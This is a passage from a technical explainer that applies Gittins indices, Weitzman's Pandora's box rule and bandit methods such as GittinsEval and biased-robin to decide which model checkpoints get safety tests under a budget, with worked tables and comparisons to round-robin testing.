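Weber's slides include a table of indices at β = 0.9, and Villar and colleagues give the values at 0.99. For checkpoints with a uniform prior and at most two tests, the results are:

| Results so far | Posterior for the failure rate | Mean | Index at 0.9 | Index minus mean at 0.9 | Index at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.703 | 0.203 | 0.870 |
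| One failure | Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.133 | 0.910 |
| One pass | Beta(1, 2) | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.701 |
| One failure, one pass | Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.635 | 0.135 | 0.784 |

If these four were the only candidates, the next test would go to the one that has failed its only test.

The untested checkpoint and the one with mixed results both have a mean of 0.5, but the second has a lower index because its two results make a failure rate near 1 less likely. With seven failures and seven passes, the mean is still 0.5, but the index drops to 0.545. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call the difference between the index and the expected immediate reward the learning component. It reflects both how uncertain the evaluator is about an arm and how far testing the arm could resolve that uncertainty.

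Because of the learning component, a checkpoint with a lower mean can have a higher index. A checkpoint with one failure in three tests has a mean of 0.400 and an index of 0.5163, while one with five failures in eleven tests has a mean of 0.462 and an index of 0.5156. The rule selects the first, although the second is more likely to fail its next test.

The table also gives the stopping rule behind the value of 0.703. The evaluator stays with a new checkpoint until its index falls below this starting value. A pass on the first test lowers the index to 0.500, so the evaluator leaves. After a failure and then a pass, the index is 0.635, and the evaluator also leaves. After two failures and then a pass, the index is 0.707, just above the starting value, so the evaluator stays.

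Ten untested checkpoints all start with an index of 0.703, so the first test can go to any of them. If the checkpoint passes, its index drops to 0.500 and the next test goes to another one. If every test is a pass, each checkpoint's index falls from 0.703 to 0.500, 0.380 and then 0.302 over its first three tests, and the evaluator always picks a checkpoint with the fewest tests so far. This is round-robin testing. When all the checkpoints start from the same prior, the two methods begin to differ only when the first failure appears.

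Suppose all ten checkpoints have passed three tests each, and one then fails its fourth. Its index rises from 0.302 to 0.434, so the evaluator tests it again. If it now passes every time, its index falls to 0.372, 0.325 and 0.287, and the evaluator switches after the third pass, when the index is below the other checkpoints' 0.302. The failure therefore leads to three extra tests in a row, whereas a round-robin evaluator would have gone straight to the next checkpoint.

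### The theorem and its conditions

At a statistics meeting in Budapest in 1972, John Gittins and D. M. Jones presented the main result, that always testing the arm with the highest index maximises the expected total discounted reward. They published it in 1974. Gittins developed the theory in a 1979 paper, where he called the index the "dynamic allocation index". In 1980 Peter Whittle derived the result from the option to retire on a sure payoff. According to Weber, Whittle illustrated how unexpected the solution was with a story about a well-known colleague who was asked what he would say if he heard that the multi-armed bandit problem had been solved, and who replied that it wasn't the kind of problem that could be solved.

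Direct calculation had been difficult because the evaluator's choice depends on the results of every checkpoint at once, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of checkpoints. By Villar and colleagues' formula, direct calculation over a horizon of 100 tests takes about 1.1 billion steps for three checkpoints and about 4 × 10²⁰ for ten. Computing the indices takes about 4,900 steps for any number of checkpoints, because each index depends on one checkpoint alone.

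That separation holds only under certain conditions. Cowan and Katehakis (2014) state several of them when describing the problem in *Multiarmed Bandits under General Depreciation and Commitment*. The arms are independent, and inactive arms stay frozen and yield no reward. The full set of conditions for checkpoints is as follows.

*The checkpoints are independent.* Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are likely to violate this, since they share most of their training.

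*Untested checkpoints do not change.* A saved set of weights meets this condition better than most things bandit theory describes, but the condition also covers the evaluator's beliefs. If the developer replaces the grading model or the pool of test items partway through testing, the old counts no longer describe the failure rate the next test will sample.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator runs one test at a time and sees the result before choosing the next, so it does not cover parallel tests. In *Index-based policies for discounted multi-armed bandits on parallel machines*, Glazebrook and Wilkinson found rules for the parallel case whose expected reward falls short of the optimum by an amount at most proportional to the discount rate. Most of these rules assign each arm to a machine once, at the start, and each machine then works through its own arms optimally. A developer with two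 testing stations could similarly give five checkpoints to each, but the split has to take the indices into account.

*Only the tested checkpoint yields a reward.* This assumption fails if a fault found in one checkpoint also counts as found in its neighbours, or if the evaluator earns a reward from a checkpoint just by leaving it in the pool.

The discount factor is known and constant, and testing has no fixed end, so a checkpoint's index depends only on its own results and not on the date. With a deadline, the same results would give a lower index late in the budget, because little time would remain to use what a test reveals.

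The theorem also assumes that the prior is correct. The evaluator maximises the reward averaged over the prior distribution of failure rates, which does not guarantee a good result on ten particular checkpoints if the prior was badly wrong.

Scully and Terenin prove that, when all these conditions hold, a rule is optimal if and only if it always chooses an arm with the highest index. Round-robin therefore loses some expected reward whenever it has a real chance of testing a checkpoint whose index is not the highest. But Scully and Terenin call the theorem fragile, because its proof often fails completely in more general problems. The index may still perform well in those problems, but showing that requires other evidence.

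### Weber's proof

Weber's slides list more than twenty later proofs and variations. Many of the early arguments show that swapping the order of two choices cannot improve the total. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives a short proof that avoids such swaps and can be explained in terms of fees.

Suppose the evaluator keeps the reward from each test but pays a fee to run it. For a single checkpoint, Weber defines the fair charge as the highest constant fee at which the evaluator would still run at least one test, if free to quit at any time afterwards. The fair charge equals the Gittins index, because paying λ for a test has the same effect as giving up a sure payoff of λ. At this fee, the best the evaluator can do is break even on average, by testing until the index falls below the fee and then quitting.

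Now let the fee come down instead of making the evaluator quit. Whenever the index of a checkpoint falls below its current fee, the fee drops to the new index, and it never goes back up. Weber calls this falling fee the prevailing charge. Take two checkpoints at β = 0.9:

| Checkpoint | Results, in order | Index before each test | Fee for each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failure, pass, pass, pass | 0.703, 0.800, 0.635, 0.516 | 0.703, 0.703, 0.635, 0.516 |
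| B | pass, failure, pass | 0.703, 0.500, 0.635 | 0.703, 0.500, 0.500 |

The first step of the proof is to show that no testing rule can profit on average while paying these fees. On a single checkpoint the evaluator can at best break even, and switching among several does not help. This requires the checkpoints to be independent, because otherwise the evaluator could learn from a result on checkpoint B when checkpoint A was about to be profitable. A must also stay unchanged while the evaluator tests other checkpoints, and the evaluator must not earn anything from A without paying its fee. Because the discount factor is constant, a pause of *k* tests multiplies all of A's later rewards and fees by the same β^*k*, which cannot turn a loss into a profit. So the expected discounted reward of any rule is at most the expected discounted fees it pays.

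The next step is to find the testing rule that pays the most in fees. Because the checkpoints are independent and do not change while they wait, the order of testing does not affect each checkpoint's sequence of fees. The evaluator runs one test at a time, so a testing rule merges these sequences into a single list. Earlier fees count more, and each checkpoint's fees never rise, so the discounted total is largest when the merged list runs from highest to lowest. For A and B, that list is 0.703, 0.703, 0.703, 0.635, 0.516, 0.500, 0.500. Always testing the checkpoint with the highest index produces this order. Round-robin testing alternates between A and B and pays 0.703, 0.703, 0.703, 0.500, 0.635, and so on, which puts 0.500 ahead of 0.635.

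Finally, the index rule breaks even because it leaves a checkpoint only when the index has fallen to a new low, which is when the evaluator would have quit under the old fee. A rule that leaves earlier can lose money. Round-robin leaves A after its first failure, when the index is 0.800 and the fee is only 0.703, postponing a test worth more than its fee.

Together, the three steps give a chain:

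reward of any rule ≤ fees paid by that rule ≤ fees paid by the index rule = reward of the index rule

Under round-robin testing, the first inequality can be strict because round-robin interrupts the testing of checkpoints that have just begun to fail, and the second can be strict because it uses early tests on checkpoints with low fees.

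## An index that prices tests instead of discounting them

A second version of the Gittins index better suits a developer who is choosing a release candidate and gains nothing from the tests themselves. Instead of applying a discount factor, it subtracts a penalty for each test, measured in units of safety score. High scores are good again, so a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

### Pandora's box

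*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves the simplest case, in which a single payment reveals everything about an option. Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize whose value is independent of the others. She knows the probability distribution of each value but must pay a fee to open a box and see its prize. She can open as many boxes as she likes, in any order, but she keeps only the best prize she finds.

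For a developer, each box is a checkpoint, opening it means running a full evaluation, and the prize is the resulting safety score. The developer aims to maximise the released checkpoint's score minus the total cost of the evaluations.

Suppose Pandora already holds a prize worth *g*. Opening another box, with prize *v* and fee *c*, helps her only if *v* is larger than *g*, so the expected improvement is E[max(*v* − *g*, 0)]. If *g* is low, this is more than the fee and she should open the box. If *g* is high enough, it is less and she should leave the box closed. The index is the value at which she is indifferent:

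E[max(*v* − *g*, 0)] = *c*

Weitzman called this value the box's reservation price. It is the lump-sum form of the Gittins index without discounting. Pandora should open the box with the highest index and stop when the best prize in hand is worth more than the index of every closed box.

Scully and Terenin give an example in which the box with the better expected result is not the one to open first. Pandora holds a prize of 10, and two closed boxes cost 1 each to open. The first contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability. The second contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If she could open only one box, the first would be better, with an expected result after costs of 11, compared with 10.6 for the second. But the indices are 12 for the first and 13 for the second, so she should start with the second. Starting there yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 if she starts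 with the first, because once she has found 14 it isn't worth paying to look for 18.

### Two checkpoints and one price

Suppose a full evaluation costs the equivalent of 0.002 of safety score, meaning the developer would pay for it if it raised the released checkpoint's expected score by at least 0.2 percentage points. The developer is fairly sure of checkpoint A's score and much less sure of checkpoint B's, which has a slightly lower expected value.

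If the developer's beliefs about a score follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the equation for the index becomes

*s* × [φ(*z*) − *z*(1 − Φ(*z*))] = *c*, where *z* = (*g* − *m*)/*s*

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. For A, the bracket must equal 0.002/0.02 = 0.1, which gives *z* = 0.902. For B, it must equal 0.002/0.06 = 0.033, which gives *z* = 1.443. The last column of the table repeats the calculation at five times the price.

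| Checkpoint | Expected score | Standard deviation | Index at a price of 0.002 | Index at a price of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.918 | 0.896 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.967 | 0.916 |

The evaluator tests B first, although A probably has the better score. If B scores above 0.918, which happens with probability of about 26%, the evaluator releases B without testing A. Otherwise the evaluator tests A too and releases the better of the two. The released checkpoint's score minus the cost of testing averages 0.9129.

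Starting with A would give 0.9125. A would have to score above 0.967 to make testing B unnecessary, and the probability of that is less than one in a thousand, so the evaluator would nearly always run both evaluations. The difference of 0.0004 is a fifth of the price of one evaluation. It comes entirely from the chance to stop early, so the order doesn't matter to an evaluator who intends to run both evaluations anyway.

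A higher price lowers both indices, and A's index falls below A's expected score. The price therefore determines how much the evaluator values uncertainty, as the discount factor does in the classical index.

Weitzman pointed out that the index does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. Moving probability between scores below *g* does not change the expected improvement, so B's index would be the same whether its poor scores were around 0.80 or around 0.30. This does no harm if the evaluation reliably detects a poor checkpoint, because the evaluator then rejects it. But if the evaluation can miss a severe fault, favoring uncertain checkpoints is riskier than the formula implies.

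A preference for uncertainty also disappears if the developer only needs a checkpoint that meets a fixed limit and considers all such checkpoints equally good. Each box then contains the same prize *R* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing. The index is *R* − *c*/*p*, so the evaluator starts with the checkpoint that has the highest probability of passing per unit of cost. Suppose one checkpoint has a 50% chance of meeting the limit and costs 1 to evaluate, and another has a 90% chance and costs 3. Starting with the first costs 2.5 on average, compared with 3.1 for starting with the second. When all the checkpoints cost the same, the evaluator should start with the one most likely to pass.

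### Where Pandora's rule stops being optimal

The rule assumes that Pandora may open every box. Weitzman showed that it can fail if she may open only some of them. In the example above, a developer who can run only one evaluation and must release the checkpoint tested should choose A, with an expected score of 0.90, even though B has the higher index. B is the better starting point only because A remains available afterwards. A fixed budget imposes a similar restriction, so the priced index does not automatically solve the 400-test problem.

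Pandora also cannot take a prize from a closed box. Suppose the developer were willing to release A untested, with an expected score of 0.90. It would then do better to test B first, release B if it scores above 0.918, test A as well if B scores between 0.882 and 0.918, and release A untested if B scores below 0.882. This plan averages about 0.9138 after costs, compared with 0.9129 for Pandora's rule.

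With only two checkpoints, the developer can work out such a plan directly. In general, as Scully and Terenin explain, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. It is hard because a closed box now offers two actions, opening it or taking it unopened, and the better one can depend on what is in the other boxes. An index calculated from one box alone cannot take this into account.

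Few developers would want to release a checkpoint without any safety tests, so the ban on choosing unopened boxes seems reasonable when one evaluation reveals everything. The ban is more restrictive when an evaluation consists of hundreds of small tests, because a box then counts as open only after the last test.

### Paying for an evaluation in instalments

Weitzman noted that his model left out pay-as-you-go research, in which the researcher can abandon a project that starts to look poor. The Gittins index can handle this as long as the options remain independent. Scully and Terenin describe a two-stage box, in which the evaluator pays once to see a label with partial information and again to see the prize. The evaluator calculates the index for the second stage, then uses it to calculate the index for the first.

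For example, suppose B's evaluation is split into two halves priced at 0.001 each, and the first half removes three quarters of the variance in the developer's beliefs about B's score. B's starting index rises from 0.967 to about 0.980, although the total price and the information are the same, because the evaluator can now stop testing B halfway and save 0.001.

After the first half, B's index is its new expected score plus 0.043. If the expected score is still 0.88, the index is 0.923, above A's 0.918, and the evaluator finishes testing B. If the expected score has dropped to 0.86, the index is 0.903, below A's, so the evaluator switches to A and might return to B later.

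Xie, He and Cao's *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (September 2026) extended this calculation to evaluations with many small batches of tests. It is the closest published application to the checkpoint problem. Its method, GittinsEval, chooses among language-model configurations, such as combinations of a model and a prompt. Their earlier workshop version (2026) lists model checkpoints among the candidates that an evaluation might compare, but neither version reports an experiment on them.

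### How GittinsEval updates its estimates

GittinsEval replaces the Beta distribution with a normal one. Its general prior for every candidate has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The evaluator tests a candidate on a batch of questions and treats the average result as a noisy measurement of its score.

For a batch of *B* pass-or-fail questions, the variance of this average is *p*(1−*p*)/*B*, where *p* is the unknown score. GittinsEval always uses 1/(4*B*), the largest value the variance can have. If *v* is the variance of the evaluator's current beliefs and τ² is the variance of the measurement, the new mean is

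new mean = old mean + [*v*/(*v* + τ²)] × (batch average − old mean)

and 1/*v* increases by 1/τ². With batches of eight questions, τ² is 1/32 and the updates are as follows:

| Batch | Weight on the new result | Standard deviation of the change in the mean | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.56 | 0.150 | 0.132 |
| Second | 0.36 | 0.079 | 0.106 |
| Fifth | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.074 |

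If a candidate passes all eight questions in its first batch, its mean rises from 0.5 to 0.78. A second perfect batch raises it to 0.86.

Before each batch, the evaluator knows how large the change in the mean is likely to be, but not its direction. The mean therefore follows a random walk with steps that shrink as testing continues. The remaining uncertainty depends only on how many tests the candidate has taken, so the evaluator can calculate all the step sizes before testing begins. With a Beta distribution, the uncertainty would also depend on how many tests the candidate passed.

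This simplification causes larger errors on safety tests than on difficult mathematics. For a checkpoint with a safety score of 0.95, a single test result has a variance of 0.0475, but GittinsEval assumes 0.25, more than five times as much. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their value may be too high for very easy or very hard tasks. With the general prior, a checkpoint that has passed 38 of 40 tests gets an estimated score of only 0.889, because the method treats the results as noisier than they are and keeps the estimate too close to 0.5. An evaluator could use a smaller noise value for safety tests, but would need to be confident that every checkpoint in the pool has a high score.

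GittinsEval also takes into account that the question set is finite. It estimates a candidate's average over all questions in the set by combining the observed answers with predictions for the rest. Once the candidate has answered every question, this average is known exactly. But a developer who has run all 400 prompts in a safety test would still be unsure how the checkpoint would behave on new ones.

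### From the random walk to an index

The next step is to find out how good an alternative must be before it is no longer worth testing a given candidate. Let *s* be the candidate's current mean, *n* the number of batches it has completed and α the value of the alternative. If the full set takes *H* batches, the evaluator who has finished them takes the better of the two values:

*V*_*H*(*s*; α) = max{*s*, α}

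Before that, the evaluator either takes the alternative or pays *c* for one more batch:

*V*_*n*(*s*; α) = max{α, −*c* + E[*V*_(*n*+1)(*S*_(*n*+1); α)]}

*S*_(*n*+1) is the mean after the next batch, which is still uncertain. The Gittins index is the smallest α at which taking the alternative is at least as good as testing. The equation resembles the Bellman equation for the discounted index, but it has a price in place of the discount factor. It also has an end point, unlike the discounted version, because testing a candidate stops when the questions run out.

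The normal distribution makes the solution simple to use. Adding 0.01 to both *s* and α changes neither the random steps nor the comparison between the two options, so only the difference between *s* and α matters. For each number of completed batches there is one difference, *r*_*n*, at which the evaluator is indifferent, and the index is

*G* = *s* − *r*_*n*

The number *r*_*n* is usually negative, since it can be worth testing a candidate that is somewhat behind. In the example with one full evaluation per checkpoint, it was −0.018 for A and −0.087 for B. This number depends on the price, the prior variance, the noise and the number of batches, but not on the candidate's results. The evaluator can therefore calculate every *r*_*n* in advance, working backwards from the last batch. During testing, finding an index takes one table lookup and one subtraction. In the experiments, the running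 time was close to that of UCB-E, a standard bandit rule for finding the best arm.

GittinsEval then repeatedly tests the unfinished candidate with the highest index on a new batch and updates that candidate's mean and index. Once a candidate has answered every question, its index is its actual score. Testing can stop when a finished candidate has the highest index, just as Pandora stops when the best prize she has found exceeds the index of every closed box.

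### Which candidate to recommend

Under Pandora's rule, an evaluator who runs out of money before fully testing any candidate would have nothing to recommend. GittinsEval therefore has a separate recommendation rule that also considers partly tested candidates. It picks the candidate whose mean minus one standard deviation is highest.

For example, suppose the prior has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10. One checkpoint passes 35 of 40 tests, which gives it a mean of 0.885 and a standard deviation of 0.062 under GittinsEval's noise assumption. Another has taken no tests. A developer choosing by the mean would release the untested checkpoint. Subtracting one standard deviation gives the tested checkpoint 0.823 and the untested one 0.80, so the developer would release the tested one. This is much closer to what a safety team would want, although a prior with a small enough standard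 deviation could still put an untested checkpoint first. A developer could prevent that by requiring a minimum number of tests.

If the model is right, choosing the candidate with the highest mean gives the lowest expected simple regret, so subtracting the standard deviation can lead to a choice with a lower expected score. Xie and colleagues prove that their rule never picks a candidate with a larger standard deviation than the highest-mean candidate, and that the loss in expected score is never larger than the reduction in standard deviation. In the example, the rule lowers the expected score by 0.015 and the standard deviation by 0.038.

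The main practical benefit of subtracting the standard deviation from the mean is a more stable recommendation. In one GSM8K run with the general prior, Xie and colleagues found that this reduced the number of changes to the recommended configuration from 139 to 38, and the average simple regret from 0.048 to 0.029. With a prior adjusted to the benchmark, changes fell from 49 to 37 and average regret barely changed. They chose this run because the effect was especially clear, so it does not indicate the typical size of the gain.

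### What the optimality proof covers

Xie and colleagues prove that their index rule maximises the expected score of the recommended candidate minus the total cost of testing, but only among rules that recommend a fully tested candidate, a condition they call required completion. The proof also assumes that the candidates are independent, the normal model is correct, and the evaluator knows the costs in advance and makes decisions only between batches.

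It does not cover recommending a partly tested candidate, which brings back the problem of unopened boxes. It also does not cover an evaluator who keeps testing after the stopping signal or who has a fixed budget. Most of the published results concern these cases, since they compare recommendations at successive points up to a budget limit, usually before the recommended candidate has answered every question. The support for using GittinsEval in this way is therefore experimental.

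The requirement to finish a checkpoint matters even more when there are few candidates. Suppose ten checkpoints must each be tested on the same 400 safety prompts, and the budget is 400 tests. Finishing one checkpoint would use the entire budget, so the evaluator could not compare it with another, and the rule with the optimality proof would be of no use. With a set of 40 prompts, the budget would cover all ten checkpoints, but finishing them all would be round-robin testing.

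### Results on capability benchmarks

Xie and colleagues ran GittinsEval on existing tables containing every candidate's answer to every question. The method had access only to the answers it spent its testing budget on. The researchers used the complete tables to calculate its simple regret.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Questions per candidate | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 122 | 1,000 | Right or wrong |
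| PIQA | 103 | 1,000 | Right or wrong |
| AlpacaEval | 152 | 805 | Preference over another model's answer, from 0 to 1 |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 1,500 per subject | 100 to 1,534 | Right or wrong |

AlpacaEval measures how well models follow instructions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. The MMLU candidates combine 15 models with 100 prompt templates. Each method could spend 10% of what it would cost to test every candidate on every question. The researchers repeated the runs with equal costs for all candidates and with costs based on the models' published prices.

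GittinsEval often reached almost zero simple regret after using 1–2% of the budget for exhaustive testing. On GSM8K, that is 1,220 to 2,440 answers, or an average of 10 to 20 per configuration, which isn't far below the 40 tests that each checkpoint gets under round-robin in the example. On an MMLU subject with 100 questions, it is an average of only one or two answers per candidate. That can be enough if many candidates are plainly poor and several are close to the best.

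The stopping signal usually came at 1–10% of the exhaustive cost, after regret had levelled off. The signal cannot come until one candidate has answered every question, which takes about 0.8% of the exhaustive cost on GSM8K and less than 0.1% on MMLU when all costs are equal. With ten checkpoints, the minimum would be 10%.

How GittinsEval compared with other methods depended on the benchmark. PBGI uses the Pandora's box index in its original form, testing each configuration it chooses on all the questions at once, and also learns from similarities among configurations. Each choice requires a full set of answers, so a 10% budget on GSM8K covers only 12 of the 122 configurations, and PBGI chooses the first six at random. GittinsEval generally reached low regret with much less testing on GSM8K, PIQA and AlpacaEval, where it could spread small batches over many candidates. On MMLU subjects with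 few questions, a full test requires few answers, and PBGI sometimes had lower regret. BOHB, which tries candidates on small samples of the questions before testing the promising ones on more, also sometimes had lower regret on these subjects.

GittinsEval also generally matched or beat UCB-E and related methods at low budgets, with the clearest advantage on MMLU. Its lead over Thompson sampling was less consistent. Thompson sampling draws a random score for each candidate from the evaluator's current beliefs and tests the candidate with the highest draw. Like GittinsEval, it therefore favours promising and uncertain candidates, but it needs no table of indices. With equal costs, Thompson sampling performed about as well as GittinsEval on GSM8K and PIQA. Checkpoints of one model normally cost the same per test, so the equal-cost results are more relevant to a developer.

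When Xie and colleagues gave GittinsEval and Thompson sampling general priors and the same kind of recommendation rule, Thompson sampling sometimes did better on easy MMLU subjects. Many safety tests are easy in this sense, with pass rates above 90%. The comparison also showed that some of GittinsEval's original lead came from how it made recommendations rather than how it chose tests. Recommending by the mean of the updated beliefs instead of the raw pass rate often reduced regret substantially for both methods.

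### Priors, batches and the price

GittinsEval has three main settings, and Xie and colleagues examined each of them.

The first is the prior. Besides the general prior, they tried informed priors that matched each benchmark's difficulty, such as a mean of 0.2 for GSM8K and 0.75 for the easiest MMLU subjects. All the candidates on a benchmark shared the same prior, so it did not reveal which was best. The informed priors usually reduced regret faster, especially on hard subjects. In the workshop version, Xie and colleagues found them less effective on easy datasets and suggested that they were poorly calibrated there.

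The second is the batch size. On GSM8K, PIQA and AlpacaEval, batches of 8 gave lower regret early on than batches of 16 or 32, because the evaluator could react to results sooner. The regret curves converged as the budget grew. A developer with a budget large enough for many batches could therefore run larger batches in parallel with little added regret.

The third is the price per question. Xie and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 of score in the equal-cost setting and chose 0.0001 for the main results. The highest price gave the earliest stopping signals but often higher regret at the start. With the lowest price, testing went on longer, and on some MMLU subjects the budget ran out before the signal came. The price also affects which candidate the method tests next, so it matters even to an evaluator who ignores the stopping signal.

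Xie and colleagues chose all three settings using the same benchmarks on which they reported the main results. They based the informed priors on average scores from the complete tables of answers, which an evaluator would not have at the start. They acknowledge this and note that a new evaluation would need to get this information from related tasks or a separate calibration sample. The results with informed priors are therefore best read as those of a well-tuned GittinsEval, and a developer using it for the first time should expect somewhat worse performance.

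The chosen price would probably be too high for comparing checkpoints. At 0.0001 per test, 400 tests on one checkpoint cost 0.04 of safety score. If the two best checkpoints have scores of 0.95 and 0.93, picking the better one gains only 0.02, half the cost of those tests. Prices in this range made sense for candidates with widely different accuracies, but the price would have to be much lower for checkpoints only a few points apart. A developer who regards a small rise in the failure rate as serious would lower it further.

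### From configurations to safety tests

None of the experiments used safety tests. GSM8K and MMLU score whether an answer is correct, and simple regret on them treats all wrong answers as equally bad. A safety evaluation may need separate limits for several hazards, or may depend on failures so rare that most batches contain none.

The candidates also came from different models, prompts and settings, so many were easy to rule out. Neighbouring checkpoints of a single training run are likely to have closer scores and related results. Xie and colleagues tried a variant that models such similarities among candidates, with mixed success.

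The experiments also lacked a round-robin baseline, so they don't show how much of GittinsEval's saving comes from the index. Its low regret at 1–2% of the cost of exhaustive testing does show that an evaluator can often find a good configuration without testing everything. But giving every configuration ten questions on GSM8K would also take only 1% of the cost of exhaustive testing. Xue and colleagues did include equal allocation, and at about ten evaluations per configuration on GSM8K, it came fairly close to their adaptive method.

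No published work appears to use the Gittins index to allocate safety tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a related adaptive approach, in which evaluators keep sampling where uncertainty is high and stop once they reach a preset precision. For a 95% interval of ±3 percentage points, a checkpoint with a safety score of 0.95 needs about 200 tests and one with a score of 0.70 needs about 900. AISI also discusses methods that reduce the number of tests by choosing the most informative tasks for each model. These typically need a bank of tasks whose difficulty is known, which may not exist for new or safety-critical benchmarks. GittinsEval draws its questions at random and doesn't need such a bank.

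## Comparing the index with round-robin under a fixed budget

A fixed budget breaks the conditions of Gittins' theorem, so only experiments or direct calculation can show how the index compares with round-robin. Madani and colleagues used both. They model the candidates as *n* coins with unknown chances of landing heads. A coin corresponds to a checkpoint, a flip to a test and heads to a pass. The evaluator makes a fixed number of flips, which earn no reward, and then picks one coin. Regret here means simple regret, averaged over everything the evaluator does not know.

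### Seven rules for flipping coins

The Gittins index needs a discount factor, which the coins problem lacks. Madani and colleagues set it to 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of flips left, so that the expected number of flips under discounting equals the remaining budget. The factor is 0.975 with 40 flips left, 0.9 with 10 and 0.5 with 2. With one flip left it is 0, and the index is the coin's mean.

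They compared this version of the index with six other rules:

| Rule | Where the next flip goes |
|---|---|
| Round-robin | The next coin in turn |
| Random | A coin drawn at random |
| Greedy | The coin whose flip would most improve the choice if no more flips followed |
| Interval estimation | The coin with the highest mean plus 1.96 standard deviations |
| Single-coin look-ahead | The coin that would most improve the choice if it got all the remaining flips |
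| Gittins | The coin with the highest index at a discount factor of 1 − 1/*s* |
| Biased-robin | The same coin until it lands tails, then the next in turn |

Under every rule, the evaluator finally picks the coin with the highest mean.

The main experiments allowed 40 flips for 10 coins or 70 flips for 30 coins. In each trial, the computer drew every coin's chance of heads from the same prior. Each plotted point averages at least 1,000 trials. The 30-coin experiment used a uniform prior. The 10-coin experiments also used skewed priors, including Beta(10, 1), which has a mean of 0.91 and most closely resembles a typical safety test.

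Biased-robin and single-coin look-ahead consistently had the lowest regret. On problems with up to about ten coins and ten flips, Madani and colleagues could find the best possible rule by exhaustive search, and both rules came very close to it. Their lead over the other rules grew with more coins and with priors skewed towards heads. With 30 coins, biased-robin also did better than look-ahead. The Gittins rule did reasonably well but explored too little and did worse than biased-robin.

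Two of the other adaptive rules failed, including greedy. With uniform priors, once one coin has landed heads, no single further flip can improve the expected choice, so greedy scores every coin the same and wastes flips on an arbitrary one.

Interval estimation, like the Gittins index, tests promising and uncertain coins, but it can turn into round-robin. It scores each coin by its mean plus 1.96 standard deviations, so an untested coin with a Beta(10, 1) prior scores 1.072. If the coin lands heads, its mean rises by 0.008 but the added margin shrinks by 0.012, and its score drops to 1.067. The evaluator therefore moves on to an untested coin even after a success. Adding a fixed multiple of the standard deviation does not guarantee that a rule will do better than round-robin.

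### How well round-robin does

With uniform priors, round-robin's regret has an exact formula. If each of *n* coins gets *a* flips, every number of heads from 0 to *a* is equally likely for each coin. The probability that the highest number is *h* is therefore [(*h*+1)^*n* − *h*^*n*]/(*a*+1)^*n*. A coin with *h* heads has a mean of (*h*+1)/(*a*+2), and the best of *n* coins has an expected score of *n*/(*n*+1). This gives

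regret = *n*/(*n*+1) − Σ [(*h*+1)^*n* − *h*^*n*]/(*a*+1)^*n* × (*h*+1)/(*a*+2)

where the sum runs from *h* = 0 to *h* = *a*. For ten coins, the results are:

| Flips per coin | Total flips | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.409 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.243 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.040 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.010 |

With four flips each, there is an 89% chance that at least one coin lands heads every time, and on average two coins do. Coins with four heads tie for first place with a mean of 0.833, and round-robin has no flips left to separate them. An adaptive rule can use fewer flips on coins that land tails early and more on the leaders.

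Kapoor (2005), in *Learning and Classifying Under Hard Budgets*, reports the expected regret of biased-robin on three problems with uniform priors. The formula gives round-robin's regret on the same problems:

| Coins | Flips | Round-robin | Biased-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.149 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.163 | 0.072 |

With ten coins, round-robin would need between 50 and 60 flips to match what biased-robin achieved with 20.

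The possible gain is smaller for a developer with ten checkpoints and 400 tests. Round-robin's regret is then only 0.010, so a perfect rule could raise the chosen checkpoint's average score by at most one percentage point. But a percentage point can matter when most checkpoints are fairly safe. Under a Beta(10, 1) prior, the best of ten checkpoints has an expected failure rate of 1.0%. The checkpoint chosen after 40 round-robin tests of each has an expected failure rate of 2.2%, more than twice as high, although the regret is only 0.012.

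### The index against round-robin

Madani and colleagues plotted the Gittins rule and round-robin together for ten coins but did not tabulate the values. With only four flips, the comparison can be worked out by hand. If the ten coins have uniform priors and untested coins win any ties, the expected score of the coin finally picked is 0.656 under round-robin, 0.684 under the Gittins rule and 0.687 under biased-robin. The Gittins rule therefore gets most of the benefit of adapting to earlier flips.

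The small difference between the Gittins rule and biased-robin comes from a single case. Suppose the first coin lands heads, heads and tails, which gives it a mean of 0.6, and one flip remains. The Gittins rule then picks the coin with the highest mean, so it flips this coin again. That flip can't improve the evaluator's choice, because even another tails would only lower the coin's mean to that of the untested coins. Biased-robin flips an untested coin instead. If that coin lands heads, its mean rises to 0.667 and the evaluator picks it.

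In the 30-coin experiment, which is a more realistic size, the Gittins rule averaged 59 heads over 70 flips, compared with 58 for look-ahead, 54 for biased-robin and 49 for interval estimation. Round-robin would average 35, since its choice of coin doesn't depend on earlier results.

These totals put an upper bound on the Gittins rule's regret. Bubeck and colleagues point out that if an evaluator chose a coin at random, in proportion to how often each was tested, its expected score would equal the average reward per test, here 59/70, or about 0.84. Picking the coin with the highest mean is at least as good on average. The best of 30 coins has an expected score of 0.968, so the Gittins rule's regret was at most about 0.13. For round-robin, the reasoning behind the formula gives 0.171.

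The index therefore chose clearly better coins than round-robin in this experiment. Biased-robin chose better coins than the index, although the index collected five more heads than biased-robin.

### Why biased-robin explores more

Both rules stay with a coin while it keeps landing heads, provided all the coins start from the same prior. After tails, biased-robin always moves on, while the Gittins rule stays if the coin's record is good enough.

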